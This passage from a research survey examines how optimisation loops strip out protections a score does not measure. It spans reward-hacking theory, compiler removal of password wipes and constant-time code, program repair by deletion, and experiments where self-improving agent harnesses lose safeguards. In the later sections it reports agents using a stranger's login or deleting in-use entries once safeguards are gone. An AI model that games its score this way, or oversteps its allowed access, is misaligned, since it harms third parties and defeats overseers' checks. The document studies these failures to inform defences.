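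These proofs show that bad proxies exist but, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge, not how likely training is to produce one. Optimising a tradeoff proxy at least leads towards the frontier, so it would not select an agent that neither checks nor finishes anything. Optimisation can reach the worst feasible state only if the set of possibilities has an unusual shape.

### When a proxy cannot mislead

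In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a proxy is safe to optimise, however the search proceeds. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders, so a tie in either ranking does not count. If no such pair exists, the proxy and true reward are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

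The first example in "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. Whenever the proxy rises, it rises by at least 1, and the robot can lose at most 1 by not cleaning the kitchen, so the true reward never falls. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot can switch from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic alone, which raises the proxy from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.

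Leaving things out of the proxy is therefore safe here as long as everything left out matters no more, in total, than any single thing the proxy counts. A benchmark of errands meets this standard only if all the protections it omits are together worth no more than one errand. Few operators would say that protecting access to customers' accounts is worth so little.

The standard becomes harder to meet when an optimiser can adjust policies smoothly, for example by changing the probability of each action. Suppose the proxy gives two policies the same score, but the first is truly better. A small enough adjustment can raise the second policy's score while leaving it truly worse, so the proxy now ranks the worse policy higher. This reasoning leads to the theorem that, on any set of policies that permits small adjustments in every direction, a non-constant proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every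 policy exactly as the true reward does. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible does not help, because that set also permits small adjustments.

Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on a single line. Visit counts record how often a policy takes each action in each state. A fixed list of harnesses would be a finite set, but the existence of one safe proxy doesn't make the chosen benchmark safe.

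Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", because a search may never encounter the pair of policies that makes a proxy hackable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a looser definition due to Laidlaw and colleagues. It counts a proxy that correlates with the true reward as hackable only if optimising it yields less true reward than a reference policy. The result therefore depends on the choice of reference. In the effort example, optimising *x* does worse than an agent at (2, 8) but better than the wasteful one at (1, 1).

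### Losses accepted one at a time

The early steps in the effort example raised the true value. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) constructs a chain of updates that each lower the true value, even though a gate that measures the score without error accepts every update.

In an example with ten tasks, the true score is the number of tasks a program eventually solves, and the benchmark score is the number it solves within a time limit. The first program solves all ten, but too slowly to count, so its benchmark score is 0. Each update speeds up one slow task enough to count and breaks another. After five updates, the program solves five tasks quickly and fails the other five. Its benchmark score has risen from 0 to 5, while its true score has fallen from 10 to 5.

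The programs in the chain lose slow successes, which the benchmark never counted, and nothing in the chain manipulates the gate. Moser and colleagues built the chain by hand, so it proves that the gate allows a steady decline but doesn't show how often a search would find one. The gate would also have accepted an update that made one task fast and broke nothing.

They recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the lost successes. This works because the original evaluation was too short to measure them. A longer time limit would not reveal a missing permission check if the benchmark contains no stranger's login details.

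### The mechanism among the variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants of Goodhart's law are regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The loss of a protection can involve the first three.

In the regressional variant, the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly, so selecting on the proxy yields less of the goal than expected. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Similarly, a harness can win because its test runs happened to go well. If it has also lost a check, luck has helped get that deletion accepted.

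The extremal variant occurs when optimisation goes beyond the range in which the correlation held. The effort example fits, because errands and true value rise together up to (5, 5) and then diverge.

A deleted permission check best fits the causal variant of Goodhart's law. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates this variant with answer length. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are both long and good, but selecting for length alone does not improve them. Similarly, careful engineers may produce agents that both finish more errands and respect account boundaries, but that association breaks when an optimiser deletes the boundary check to finish more errands.

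*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, in which an adversary tries to game the proxy. An optimiser can remove protections without an adversary, although a proposer that understands the benchmark may find such deletions sooner.

### What economists know about unmeasured work

Economists have studied the same problem in employment contracts. A 1991 model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom describes a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for effort, stronger rewards for the measured ones lead the worker to put less effort into the rest. A teacher paid by test results, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity or teaching clear thinking. The employer may therefore do best to pay a fixed wage, even when one of the tasks is easy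 to measure.

Competition for effort plays the same role in Holmström and Milgrom's model as the shared resource does in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's. A fixed wage works there because Holmström and Milgrom assume that workers will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, including some that nobody measures. That assumption does not hold for an optimiser, which puts no effort into checking unless the score rewards it. The nearest equivalent to the workers' unmeasured work is the set of protections that people wrote into the starting harness, and weaker optimisation may leave more of them in place.

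The economic model also allows tasks to help each other, so that rewarding one increases effort on the other. Theorem 1 excludes this by assuming that every attribute uses up the resource.

### Why omission alone is not enough

An important objection to that assumption is that deleting a protection should not change a score that leaves it out. The omission alone therefore gives an optimiser that seeks higher scores no reason to delete the protection.

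The objection is correct, at least for a permission check that uses no steps, tokens or time. Removing such a check would free nothing for errands, and the proof of Theorem 1 would fail at that point. A tie between the versions with and without the check also wouldn't make a proxy hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition. Neth quotes a more careful claim by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that an optimiser "will often" set the variables left out of its objective to extreme values. Predicting that a protection will disappear requires a reason beyond its absence from the score.

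The most direct reason an optimiser removes a protection is that the protection lowers the score. A permission check may refuse legitimate requests, for example when a customer has recently changed their name. Each refusal counts as a failed task, so deleting the check raises the pass rate even if the check takes no time.

Optimisation can also favour removing protections, though less directly, when they share a limited resource with the work being scored. Checks take steps, and written rules take up tokens that the model must read on every run. The pressure to remove them depends on how scarce the resource is. If tasks take 30 steps and the limit is 1,000, removing a one-step look-up would probably gain nothing, but with a limit of 31 it could determine whether a task is finished within the limit.

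Random drift can remove a protection even when keeping it doesn't lower the score. Some gates accept edits that leave the score unchanged, and noisy scores can make a neutral deletion look like an improvement. Even a strict gate with perfect measurements will accept a neutral deletion if the same edit includes another change that raises the score, however slightly.

Drift is more likely to remove protections than to restore them, because there are many ways to break a check and few ways to write one. Suppose, for illustration, that each accepted edit has a 1 per cent chance of deleting a particular check that does not affect the score. The check then has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of surviving 100 accepted edits and about a 5 per cent chance of surviving 300. If each edit also had a 0.01 per cent chance of restoring the check when it was missing, the check would be present only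 about 1 per cent of the time in the long run. Experiments can separate drift from selection by varying how much a check lowers the score, since only selection should depend on that amount.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) draws a related distinction between a weak Goodhart's law, under which optimising a measure too far is useless for the goal, and a strong one, under which it is harmful. In the paper's statistical model, which of the two occurs depends on how the discrepancy between measure and goal is distributed. Harm is more likely when the distribution is long-tailed, meaning that very large gaps are not especially rare. The model has no shared resource, so it provides a separate explanation of how optimising a score can become harmful rather than merely useless.

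### Protections that also help the score

A protection that the score doesn't measure can still survive if it helps the agent do well on the benchmark. Suppose the look-up that identifies the owner of the login details also stops the agent from wasting steps on the wrong account. Without the look-up, the agent completes two errands on which it had previously run out of steps, but fails three others because of failed logins. The score falls from 60 to 59, and the gate rejects the deletion.

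Checks that prevent crashes, corrupted files or malformed commands often raise the score, because those failures also cause tasks to fail. An optimiser may even add such checks. Protections for people outside the task are less likely to raise it, because harming a stranger rarely causes the task to fail.

The score rewards only the part of the protection that helps complete the errands. An edit could keep the look-up, use it to find the quickest account that works, and drop the rule against using a stranger's login. The three errands would still succeed, but the stranger's account would no longer be protected.

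The support can also disappear when something else changes. If a newer model rarely confuses accounts, the look-up may save no errands while still losing two, and the deletion that the gate rejected last month would now raise the score.

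## Compilers, automatic program repair and debloating

Programmers met this problem long before anyone optimised agents. It arose in compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions; in program-repair systems, which search for patches that fix bugs; and in debloaters, which remove unwanted features from programs.

A compiler applies a series of transformations, called passes, which should make the program faster or smaller while preserving the behaviour defined by the language standard. It does not aim to raise a benchmark score, and the standard takes the place of the acceptance gate. A protection is therefore at risk if the standard does not cover it.

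### How a compiler deletes a password wipe

The best-known case is a function that handles a password. *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D'Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) gives a version in C that reads a password into an array of 64 characters, computes a hash (a short fingerprint of the password), fills the array with zeros and returns the hash. The zeros overwrite the password in case a bug elsewhere in the program lets an attacker read leftover memory.

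When the compiler optimises this function, it checks, for each store (a write to memory), whether any later instruction reads the stored value. The hash computation reads the password, so the compiler keeps that store. Nothing reads the zeros, and under the rules of C the array ceases to exist when the function returns. Writing the zeros is therefore a "dead store", and a pass called dead-store elimination deletes it. The function still returns the right hash, but the password stays in memory until something else overwrites it.

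This is not a compiler bug, because researchers have formally proved dead-store elimination correct. The widely used compiler GCC applies it by default whenever optimisation is on. D'Silva and colleagues trace the problem to the idealised machine on which such proofs rely. The values of local variables are lost on that machine when a function returns, whereas the bytes remain on a real one.

D'Silva and colleagues define a compiler as correct if the source program and the compiled program produce the same observations, where a function *obs* maps each visible state of a program to what an observer can see of it. Deleting the memory wipe is therefore correct if *obs* covers only the returned hash, but an error if *obs* also covers leftover memory. They note that the literature usually leaves the choice of *obs* implicit. The usual choice excludes leftover memory, which makes the wipe an inexpressible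 protection.

Other passes can cause similar losses. Suppose a program loads a secret into a variable only after checking that it has the right privileges. If the check usually succeeds, the compiler may move the load ahead of it and reset the variable to zero when the check fails. The variable ends up with the right value in both cases, but when the check fails, the program has already loaded the secret into memory without the right privileges.

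Compilers remove checks for arithmetic overflow for a different reason. One function in the paper multiplies the number of items by the size of each to find how much memory it needs, and stops if the product is smaller than the number of items, which would mean that the multiplication had overflowed. The C standard leaves the result of signed overflow undefined and makes the programmer responsible for avoiding it. This check runs only after the multiplication, so a compiler may assume that no overflow happened and delete it. Optimisations of this kind have introduced exploitable vulnerabilities into the Linux kernel.

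Verifying that a deletion is secure is also much harder than verifying that it is correct. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) showed that the correctness of removing dead stores can be checked in polynomial time. They also showed that checking whether the removal has introduced a new leak is undecidable in general and PSPACE-hard for finite-state programs, which in practice usually makes it infeasible for large ones. They therefore proposed an approximate method that never permits a deletion that introduces a leak but keeps some stores unnecessarily.

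### Wiping functions that are meant to survive

In 2002, someone filed a GCC bug report complaining that the optimiser was removing code needed for security. Programmers have since written many memory-wiping functions intended to survive compilation. In *Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful* (2017), Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues examined the ones used in eleven security projects. They also compiled each project with a version of the Clang compiler they had modified to report deleted wipes.

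Of the eleven projects, only Bitcoin, OpenSSH and OpenSSL had an effective wiping function and used it consistently. Four others relied on a technique that could fail in at least one configuration, and the remaining four had an effective function but sometimes called an ordinary one that the compiler could remove. The compiler deleted 51 wipes in total, 32 of which were meant to clear sensitive data. Ten of those 32 were in one file, which handled keys for the backup service Tarsnap.

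The most dependable functions are those the platform guarantees. Microsoft's compiler never removes a call to `SecureZeroMemory`, but the function exists only on Windows. The 2011 C standard defined `memset_s`, which must write to memory even if nothing reads the result, but it was optional, and Yang and colleagues found no mainstream support for it. C23 has since added a function for the same purpose, `memset_explicit`, to the main part of the standard.

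Many of the other techniques hide the wipe from the compiler. A programmer can put the wiping function in a separate file, so that its code isn't available when the compiler processes a call to it. Link-time optimisation defeats this by analysing all the files together. The programmer can also call the function through a pointer declared "volatile", meaning that its value may change at any moment. This worked with all three compilers that Yang and colleagues tested, but the standard only requires the program to read the pointer. A compiler could follow the standard and still add a check that skips the wipe if the pointer still leads to the ordinary wiping function.

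The password-hashing code in the C library musl instead hashes the real password and then runs the same code on a test password, which overwrites the memory and registers used the first time. The second run does more than wipe data, because the program compares the resulting hash with a known value to check that the code works. This extra run is slow, though, and a sufficiently thorough compiler might still shorten it.

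Yang and colleagues point out that automatic regression tests cannot catch a failed wipe, because it breaks no functionality. Somebody has to inspect the compiled program, and the result may change with a different compiler or optimisation level. Kerberos, a network authentication system, had a wipe that worked under GCC but was unreliable under Clang.

Yang and colleagues also modified the compiler's dead-store elimination to keep any store that writes a constant value to a fixed number of bytes and is dead only because the variable is about to go out of scope. On a standard set of speed tests, programs compiled this way ran within 1 per cent of their usual speed. Switching dead-store elimination off entirely changed the speed by less than 2 per cent on every test. The modified version doesn't clear copies of a secret that the compiler has placed in registers or elsewhere on the stack.

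A compiler applies the pass wherever the rules allow, without measuring whether a particular deletion helped, so even a wipe that takes almost no time is at risk. This answers the objection that leaving a protection out of the benchmark creates no incentive to delete it, because a compiler can delete it without any such incentive.

### Constant-time code that stops being constant

Cryptographic programs can reveal a secret key through the time they take to run. Constant-time programming prevents this by making the sequence of instructions and the memory addresses used the same for every secret. For example, a constant-time program chooses between *x* and *y* according to a secret bit without an "if" statement. It builds a mask of all ones or all zeros and computes (*x* AND mask) OR (*y* AND NOT mask), which handles both values every time.

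A compiler can turn this back into the "if" statement that the programmer avoided. In LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang, a pass that simplifies arithmetic matches the mask pattern and replaces it with a single "select" operation. On common desktop processors, a later stage may translate that operation into a conditional move, which takes the same time for either value. On RISC-V, a newer processor design, it may become a branch, which executes different instructions depending on the secret bit. Both give the right answer, and the C standard does not specify running time.

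*How Optimisations undermine Cryptographic Software* (Meusel, 2026) describes a function that compares two passwords character by character and deliberately continues after a mismatch, so that its running time does not show how many characters were right. Because the result can only be "no" once one character differs, GCC 15.2 at a high optimisation level produces code that leaves the loop at the first mismatch. An attacker who can time the comparison could then guess a password one character at a time.

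In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) measured how common such changes are by compiling eight cryptographic libraries with many versions of GCC and LLVM for six processor architectures. They ran each program in an emulator, changing only the secret key between runs, and compared the instructions executed and the memory addresses used. Testing a property such as noninterference requires matched runs like these. Of 5,716 compiled binaries, 7.5 per cent had at least one branch that depended on a secret, and 6.4 per cent had at least one memory access that did.

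The affected libraries included HACL*, whose source code researchers had formally verified to be free of such leaks. Older compilers seemed to introduce fewer leaks, a difference Schneider and colleagues attribute to more aggressive optimisation in newer versions. They also found one mask pattern that survived every compiler they tried, but the leaks came back when they made harmless-looking edits to this kind of code, such as moving the mask selection into its own function.

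Attackers cannot always exploit a dependence on a secret, and the study did not try to attack the libraries. However, *Compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber reference implementation* (Purnal, 2024) reported that Clang versions 15 to 18 could add a secret-dependent branch to the reference code for Kyber, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers. A rough demonstration on a laptop recovered a secret key in less than ten minutes.

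Geimer and Maurice (2025), in *Fun with flags*, looked for the compiler passes that cause leaks. They compiled the same code with an older and a newer version of each compiler, so that any additional leak could be attributed to the compiler. LLVM 18 introduced leaks into two routines of the BearSSL library that LLVM 12 had compiled safely, both in code that looks up a secret position in a table. A small set of passes caused most of the leaks. Disabling those passes with compiler options removed all the leaks that the compilers had introduced into constant-time source code in the benchmark, with little loss of speed. The detection tool compares recorded runs, so it can miss leaks that those runs do not trigger. A new compiler version may also add a leak-causing pass that these options do not disable.

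A more lasting remedy is to let programmers state the requirement. The security firm Trail of Bits has proposed an LLVM operation that selects one of two values and marks the selection as one that must stay constant-time. Every compiler pass must then preserve that property as well as the result. According to Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025), early tests by the project's own collaborators at ETH Zurich found the property intact at every optimisation level tested.

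Adoption has been slow. A similar proposal from 2018 never became part of LLVM. The new one was still under review in May 2026, when an automated run reported in LLVM's *Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection* (2026) passed more than 88,000 tests and failed one, the test of the new operation. Some compilers are proven to preserve constant-time behaviour, and *Preservation of Speculative Constant-Time by Compilation* (Arranz Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, 2025) extends this work to code that a processor runs speculatively, before it knows whether it will need the result. Geimer and Maurice observe that commonly used libraries and distributions still rely on ordinary compilers.

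### Repairing a bug by deleting the feature

Automatic program repair is closer to the loop of proposing, scoring and accepting. A repair system starts with a program, tests that it passes and at least one test that it fails because of a bug. The system generates many small edits and accepts one that makes the program pass every test. GenProg, an influential repair system, deletes statements or copies existing ones from elsewhere in the program. Its developers reported in 2012 that it had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in open-source C programs.

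Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined those patches, along with patches from two related systems, RSRepair and AE, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They first checked whether each patched program produced the right outputs on the tests, and called the patch "plausible" if it did. They then analysed whether the plausible patches were also correct, meaning that they fixed the bug for other inputs too.

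| System | Bugs reported as repaired | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |

In the table, the drop from the first column of figures to the second came from scoring errors. For instance, some test scripts checked whether a program exited normally but not what it produced. The drop from the second to the third came from weak tests, because the patches excluded at that step gave the right output on every test but were still wrong.

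Of 181 plausible patches from the three systems, 163 were equivalent to a single deletion of functionality. Such a deletion can pass the tests. For example, if a program crashes while processing an unusual type of image, removing the code for that type stops the crash, and the tests still pass unless one of them checks that such an image is processed properly. Qi and colleagues found that the patches had eliminated useful features and introduced security vulnerabilities.

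They then built Kali, a system that could only delete functionality. It removed statements, made functions return early and forced conditions to be always true or always false. Kali produced at least as many correct patches and at least as many plausible ones as each of the earlier systems. This comparison is stronger evidence than the count of deletions, because it shows that the tests hardly separated a search for repairs from a search for things to remove. But some of Kali's patches were correct, so deletion is sometimes the right repair.

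One response has been to forbid suspicious edits even if they pass the tests. *Anti-patterns in Search-Based Program Repair* (Tan, Yoshida and colleagues, 2016) lists seven kinds of edit that a repair system should reject, including deleting a control statement and adding an early exit. Such a list protects checks that no test covers. But the rules depend on an edit's form, so they can block a correct deletion or miss an edit that weakens a check without matching a listed pattern.

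### Debloating and checks that no test triggers

Debloating deliberately removes the parts of a program that a user doesn't need, partly because unused code can contain vulnerabilities. *Effective Program Debloating via Reinforcement Learning* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool called Chisel, which takes a program's source code and a script that tests the functions the user wants. Chisel repeatedly deletes some of the code and keeps the smaller version if that version passes the script. A statistical model, updated after each attempt, predicts which deletions are likely to pass. Chisel stops when removing any one remaining element would make the script fail.

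Suppose the program checks that a file name fits into a space of 4,096 characters before copying it there. If every name in the test script is short, the check never rejects one. Deleting the check makes the program smaller and changes no test result, so Chisel's objective favours deleting it. The objective penalises any code the tests don't need, even code that takes almost no time to run.

Chisel's developers knew that a reduced program might fail on new inputs. They used a fuzzer, a tool that generates large numbers of unusual inputs, to find inputs that crashed the program, then added those inputs to the test script and reduced the program again. The script then tests some protections it had previously missed. This method works best for failures that cause crashes, since a program with a missing permission check may run without crashing.

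Qian, Hu and colleagues (2019) tested Chisel's output in *RAZOR*, a paper on their own debloater. They reported that Chisel had removed safety checks, and that some of the reduced programs failed at wanted functions when given inputs that were not in the script. The failures included crashes, endless loops and wrong or missing output.

RAZOR works on compiled programs. It records which instructions run during the user's tests, then adds related paths that the tests did not take, using heuristics that differ in how far a path may depart from the recorded ones. The strictest adds only new jumps between instructions that already ran. The next also adds new instructions, provided that they call no functions, and broader ones allow more. The reduced program stops if it reaches a path that RAZOR has removed. In the file-name example, a long name would therefore end the program, whereas after Chisel's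 deletion the program would write past the end of the space. RAZOR still removed more than 70 per cent of the code, and its developers found no new security problems in the programs they tested.

*A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (Brown, Meily and colleagues, 2024) tested ten tools on 20 programs, with less encouraging results. On programs of medium or high complexity, only 22 per cent of attempts produced a usable reduced version. When the researchers fuzzed the original and reduced programs side by side and compared their behaviour, only 13 per cent of all attempts were sound and robust. By their measures, debloating typically did not improve security by a significant amount.

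### What would have kept each protection

Most of the checks lost in repair and debloating were protections that the tests could have covered but didn't. For example, one more test with a long file name would have prevented the removal of the length check, and the existing test script could have recorded the result.

Adding tests of that kind would not have saved the password wipe, because the program gives the same output with and without it. To preserve the wipe, we need either a record of what is left in memory or a language that lets the programmer require it. The guaranteed wiping functions and the proposed constant-time operation both let programmers state such requirements in the code. They protect only the places where a programmer remembers to use them, and four of the eleven projects that Yang and colleagues examined had an effective wiping function that their developers sometimes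 forgot to use.

Replacing tests with proofs solves only one of these problems. *Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization* (Ebrahimzadeh and Shaikhha, 2026) describes a compiler pass that deletes a safety check only if a solver proves that the check can never fire. The check stays if the solver finds an input that might trigger it or cannot decide. Removing the provably redundant checks made a matrix multiplication in Julia up to 3.78 times faster, so the incentive to remove checks can be strong even when most of them should stay.

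A rule like this would keep the file-name check, because some input triggers it, even if no test contains that input. The rule would still let the compiler delete the password wipe, which runs every time, because the compiler can already prove that deleting it changes nothing the standard describes.

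## Deletion experiments on self-improving agents

A compiler can delete a password wipe whenever its rules permit, no matter how little time the wipe takes. In a loop that keeps the higher-scoring version, a deletion must also pass the acceptance gate. Whether it passes depends on how much the safeguard lowers the score, on luck and on how the gate compares two versions. In experiments from October 2026, So and colleagues separated these influences. They ran 411 improvement loops under ten gate rules, plus three runs of GEPA, an existing optimiser in which a language model rewrites an agent's prompts.

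In 393 of the loops, the researchers proposed the deletions themselves, removing one of the remaining safeguards at random in each generation. The gate then compared the smaller harness with the current one on a fresh batch of tasks, usually 40. Most loops ran for eight generations. This design shows which deletions a gate accepts, but not how often an optimiser would propose them. In the other 18 loops, and in the GEPA runs, a language model wrote the edits.

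### Two agents with four safeguards each

One agent works in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as Gmail and Venmo. Its notes hold login details for several apps, and in a trap task the note for the app it needs holds another user's working login, which the task never requires. The harness has four written safeguards:

- a label on each note naming its owner
- a rule to use a noted login only if it matches the requester's own
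- a check of the account after logging in
- a general rule to use only the requester's logins.

A program that uses no language model records harm if the agent either does more than log in with the stranger's details or changes the stranger's account.

The other agent works in OpsSim, a simulated operations service, where it clears stale cache and lock entries. In its trap tasks, the notes suggest using a wildcard or administrator rights in a way that would also delete an entry still in use. Its safeguards are instructions to stay within the scope of the request, ask the owner before deleting, use administrator rights only after a permission error, and do a dry run before any wildcard deletion.

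The team measured harm in all 16 combinations of four safeguards being present or absent. The table gives some of the AppWorld results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the main model in the experiments, and for Qwen3-30B, a weaker one. The Qwen3-30B figures come from half as many trap tasks.

| Safeguards in the harness | Harm with DeepSeek | Harm with Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0% | 0% |
| Owner label only | 0% | 13% |
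| Matching rule only | 1% | 60% |
| Account check only | 42% | 40% |
| General rule only | 17% | 47% |
| None | 69% | 60% |

With DeepSeek, either the owner label or the matching rule alone keeps harm below 5 per cent. The account check would too if the audit did not count as harm the look at the stranger's account that this check requires. With Qwen3-30B, no single safeguard keeps harm below 5 per cent, so how well a harness is protected depends on the model that runs it.

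### How many deletions a harness can survive

Let *h*(*T*) be the harm rate when the harness contains the set of safeguards *T*, and let τ be the highest acceptable rate, which the researchers put at 0.05. The margin is

*m*(*T*) = min { |*T* \ *T*′| : *T*′ ⊆ *T*, *h*(*T*′) > τ }

The margin is the smallest number of safeguards missing from any subset *T*′ that allows too much harm. With DeepSeek, removing any one of the four AppWorld safeguards leaves harm at 1 per cent or less. Removing both the owner label and the matching rule raises it to 5.8 per cent, so the full harness has a margin of two. A harness with only the matching rule has a margin of one.

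The 5.8 per cent figure is close to the limit, and when the team resampled the tasks, it fell below 5 per cent in nearly half the samples. The full harness's margin never fell below two in any of them.

The measurements also confirmed that a masked deletion rarely causes visible harm. Deletions caused new harm in 1.6 per cent of trap tasks when the remaining safeguards still kept harm within the limit, and in 42 per cent when they did not. An ordinary batch of 40 tasks contained about four trap tasks, so auditing the batch would reveal new harm from a masked deletion in only about 6 per cent of decisions.

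### Drift and selection

A gate therefore decides on a masked deletion mostly by its effect on task success. Compare the two harnesses on one task, and count 1 if only the smaller harness solves it, −1 if only the current one does, and 0 otherwise. Let *g* be the average of this difference over tasks and σ its standard deviation. For a batch of *n* tasks,

*z* = *g*√*n* / σ

expresses the gain relative to the noise in the batch. A greedy gate accepts a candidate that solves more tasks in the batch than the current harness. A paired gate also requires the lead to be statistically significant. Their chances of accepting the deletion are approximately

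*P*(greedy) ≈ Φ(*z*) and *P*(paired) ≈ Φ(*z* − *z*α)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*, and *z*α is 1.645 for a test at the 5 per cent level.

So and colleagues borrow two terms from population genetics for the extremes of *z*. If a safeguard has no effect on the benchmark score, *z* is near zero and the deletion is subject to drift. The greedy gate accepts it about half the time, or somewhat less because it rejects ties, and the paired gate accepts it at most about 5 per cent of the time. If the safeguard lowers the score enough for *z* to be large, the deletion is subject to selection, and both gates usually accept it.

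Suppose that, after a deletion, 21 per cent of all tasks change from failed to solved and 6 per cent change from solved to failed. Then *g* is 0.15 and σ is about 0.5. With 20 tasks, *z* is 0.15 × √20 / 0.5, or 1.34, which is below the threshold of 1.645. With 40 tasks, *z* is 1.90 and exceeds the threshold. The paired gate's chance of accepting the deletion in one decision is about 38 per cent with 20 tasks, 60 per cent with 40 and 95 per cent with 120.

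Engineers enlarge a batch to stop changes from passing by luck. If a safeguard has no effect on success, *z* stays at zero whatever the batch size, so a larger batch does no harm. But if the safeguard lowers success even slightly, a large enough batch makes the difference statistically significant, which is a sound reason for a gate that measures only success to accept the deletion.

### Deletions accepted by luck

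The AppWorld loops with DeepSeek tested drift, because no deletion there had a *z* above 1.1 in either direction. The greedy gate accepted 48 per cent of the planted deletions and the paired gate accepted 4 per cent. A split-half gate, which applies a simplified Self-Harness rule to the two halves of the batch, accepted 44 per cent, so it gave much less protection than the paired gate's significance check.

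Five of the six greedy loops ended with harm above the limit, four of them with no safeguard left. Two of the six split-half loops also ended above it, but none of the paired loops did. Under these three gates, the loops accepted 32 deletions that left the harness protected. The 114 trap tasks in the batches for those decisions showed no new harm, so the batches gave no warning.

To check whether luck was responsible, the team estimated how often each gate would accept an edit that changed nothing. The greedy gate would accept such an edit 36 per cent of the time, and it accepted 63 per cent of masked deletions. Much of the acceptance was therefore due to noise, and the rest came from small gains that did not carry over to new tasks. The final greedy harnesses had lost their safeguards and solved 36 per cent of new trap-free tasks, compared with 40 per cent for the starting harness.

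Other work has found the same churn in agents that edit themselves. In *PACE* (2026), greedy gates accepted between 13 and 21 changes per run, and a later check with the models' randomness turned off classed 72 to 100 per cent of them as false improvements. Gates with a statistical test accepted fewer than one change per run. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured how much greedy selection inflates scores. The final score on the tasks used for selection exceeded accuracy on held-out tasks by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection tasks, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Neither study concerns safeguards, but both make it plausible that loops of this kind often accept changes by chance.

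Several researchers have therefore proposed accepting a change only if it passes a significance test. *SAGE* (2026) uses the same kind of paired test as So and colleagues. Running both versions on the same tasks keeps differences in task difficulty out of the comparison, although random variation between runs remains.

The drawback of the paired gate is that it rarely accepts any edit. It accepted an edit with a real gain of 7.5 points in only 8 per cent of decisions, compared with 96 per cent for the greedy gate. Loosening the test to the 20 per cent level raised the paired gate's rate to 54 per cent, but it then accepted 17 per cent of masked deletions. Hu and Tang found that none of the stricter rules they tried beat greedy acceptance over whole runs.

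Repeated testing also makes a rare error more likely to occur at least once. If the predicted acceptance rates stayed constant, an AppWorld harness under the paired gate would have a 19 per cent chance of being unprotected after 64 generations and a 77 per cent chance after 200. These figures are simulated projections, not observations, and are based on calibration runs that the team made before the loops.

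### Safeguards that cost something

In OpsSim, the researchers could adjust how much the safeguards reduced performance by changing the agent's step limit. With three steps per request, DeepSeek solved 30 per cent of trap-free tasks with all four safeguards and 100 per cent with none. With four steps, the safeguards did not reduce performance in the calibration tests. Steps are the kind of shared resource that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes requires.

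At three steps, the significance test gave much less protection. For DeepSeek and the stronger models GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, asking the owner was the only safeguard sufficient on its own, and the paired gate accepted 15 of 20 proposals to delete it. Of the six paired loops for each model, four ended unprotected with DeepSeek, three with GPT-6 Luna and all six with GPT-6.1 Sol. Across all the planted deletions, the paired gate accepted 9 of the 292 with *z* below the threshold and 46 of the 92 with *z* above it.

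A further experiment varied how much a single safeguard, the rule to ask the owner, reduced success. With four steps available, the simulated owner left some requests unanswered, so only this rule reduced success. The table shows how many of six loops ended unprotected at each level of reduction.

| Success lost to the safeguards | Greedy loops | Paired loops |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 0 |
| 3% | 4 | 0 |
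| 8% | 5 | 1 |
| 15% | 3 | 6 |
| 32% | 5 | 4 |

The greedy gate lost harnesses at every cost level, as expected under drift. The paired gate began to fail at a cost between 8 and 15 per cent. The drop from six to four at the highest cost could be due to chance, since each figure comes from only six loops.

Batch size matters because the paired test counts only tasks that one harness solves and the other fails. It checks whether coin tosses could easily produce the same split. Five such tasks, all in favour of the deletion, are enough at the 5 per cent level, because the probability of five heads in a row is 1/32. Four are not enough, because the probability is then 1/16. If the protection causes the agent to fail 15 per cent of tasks that it would solve without it, a batch of 20 has about three such tasks on average and a batch of 40 has about six.

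The loops behaved accordingly. At that cost, all six harnesses kept their protection with 20-task batches and lost it with 40-task batches. At a cost of 3 per cent, none lost it with 40 tasks, but five of six did with 120. At 8 per cent, one lost it with 40 tasks and five with 120.

The evidence for the largest batch is weaker, because the researchers had only 60 trap-free tasks and 60 trap tasks and reused some of them. If the test had counted each task once, it would have rejected 4 of the 10 deletions it accepted. The comparison of 20 with 40 tasks does not have this problem.

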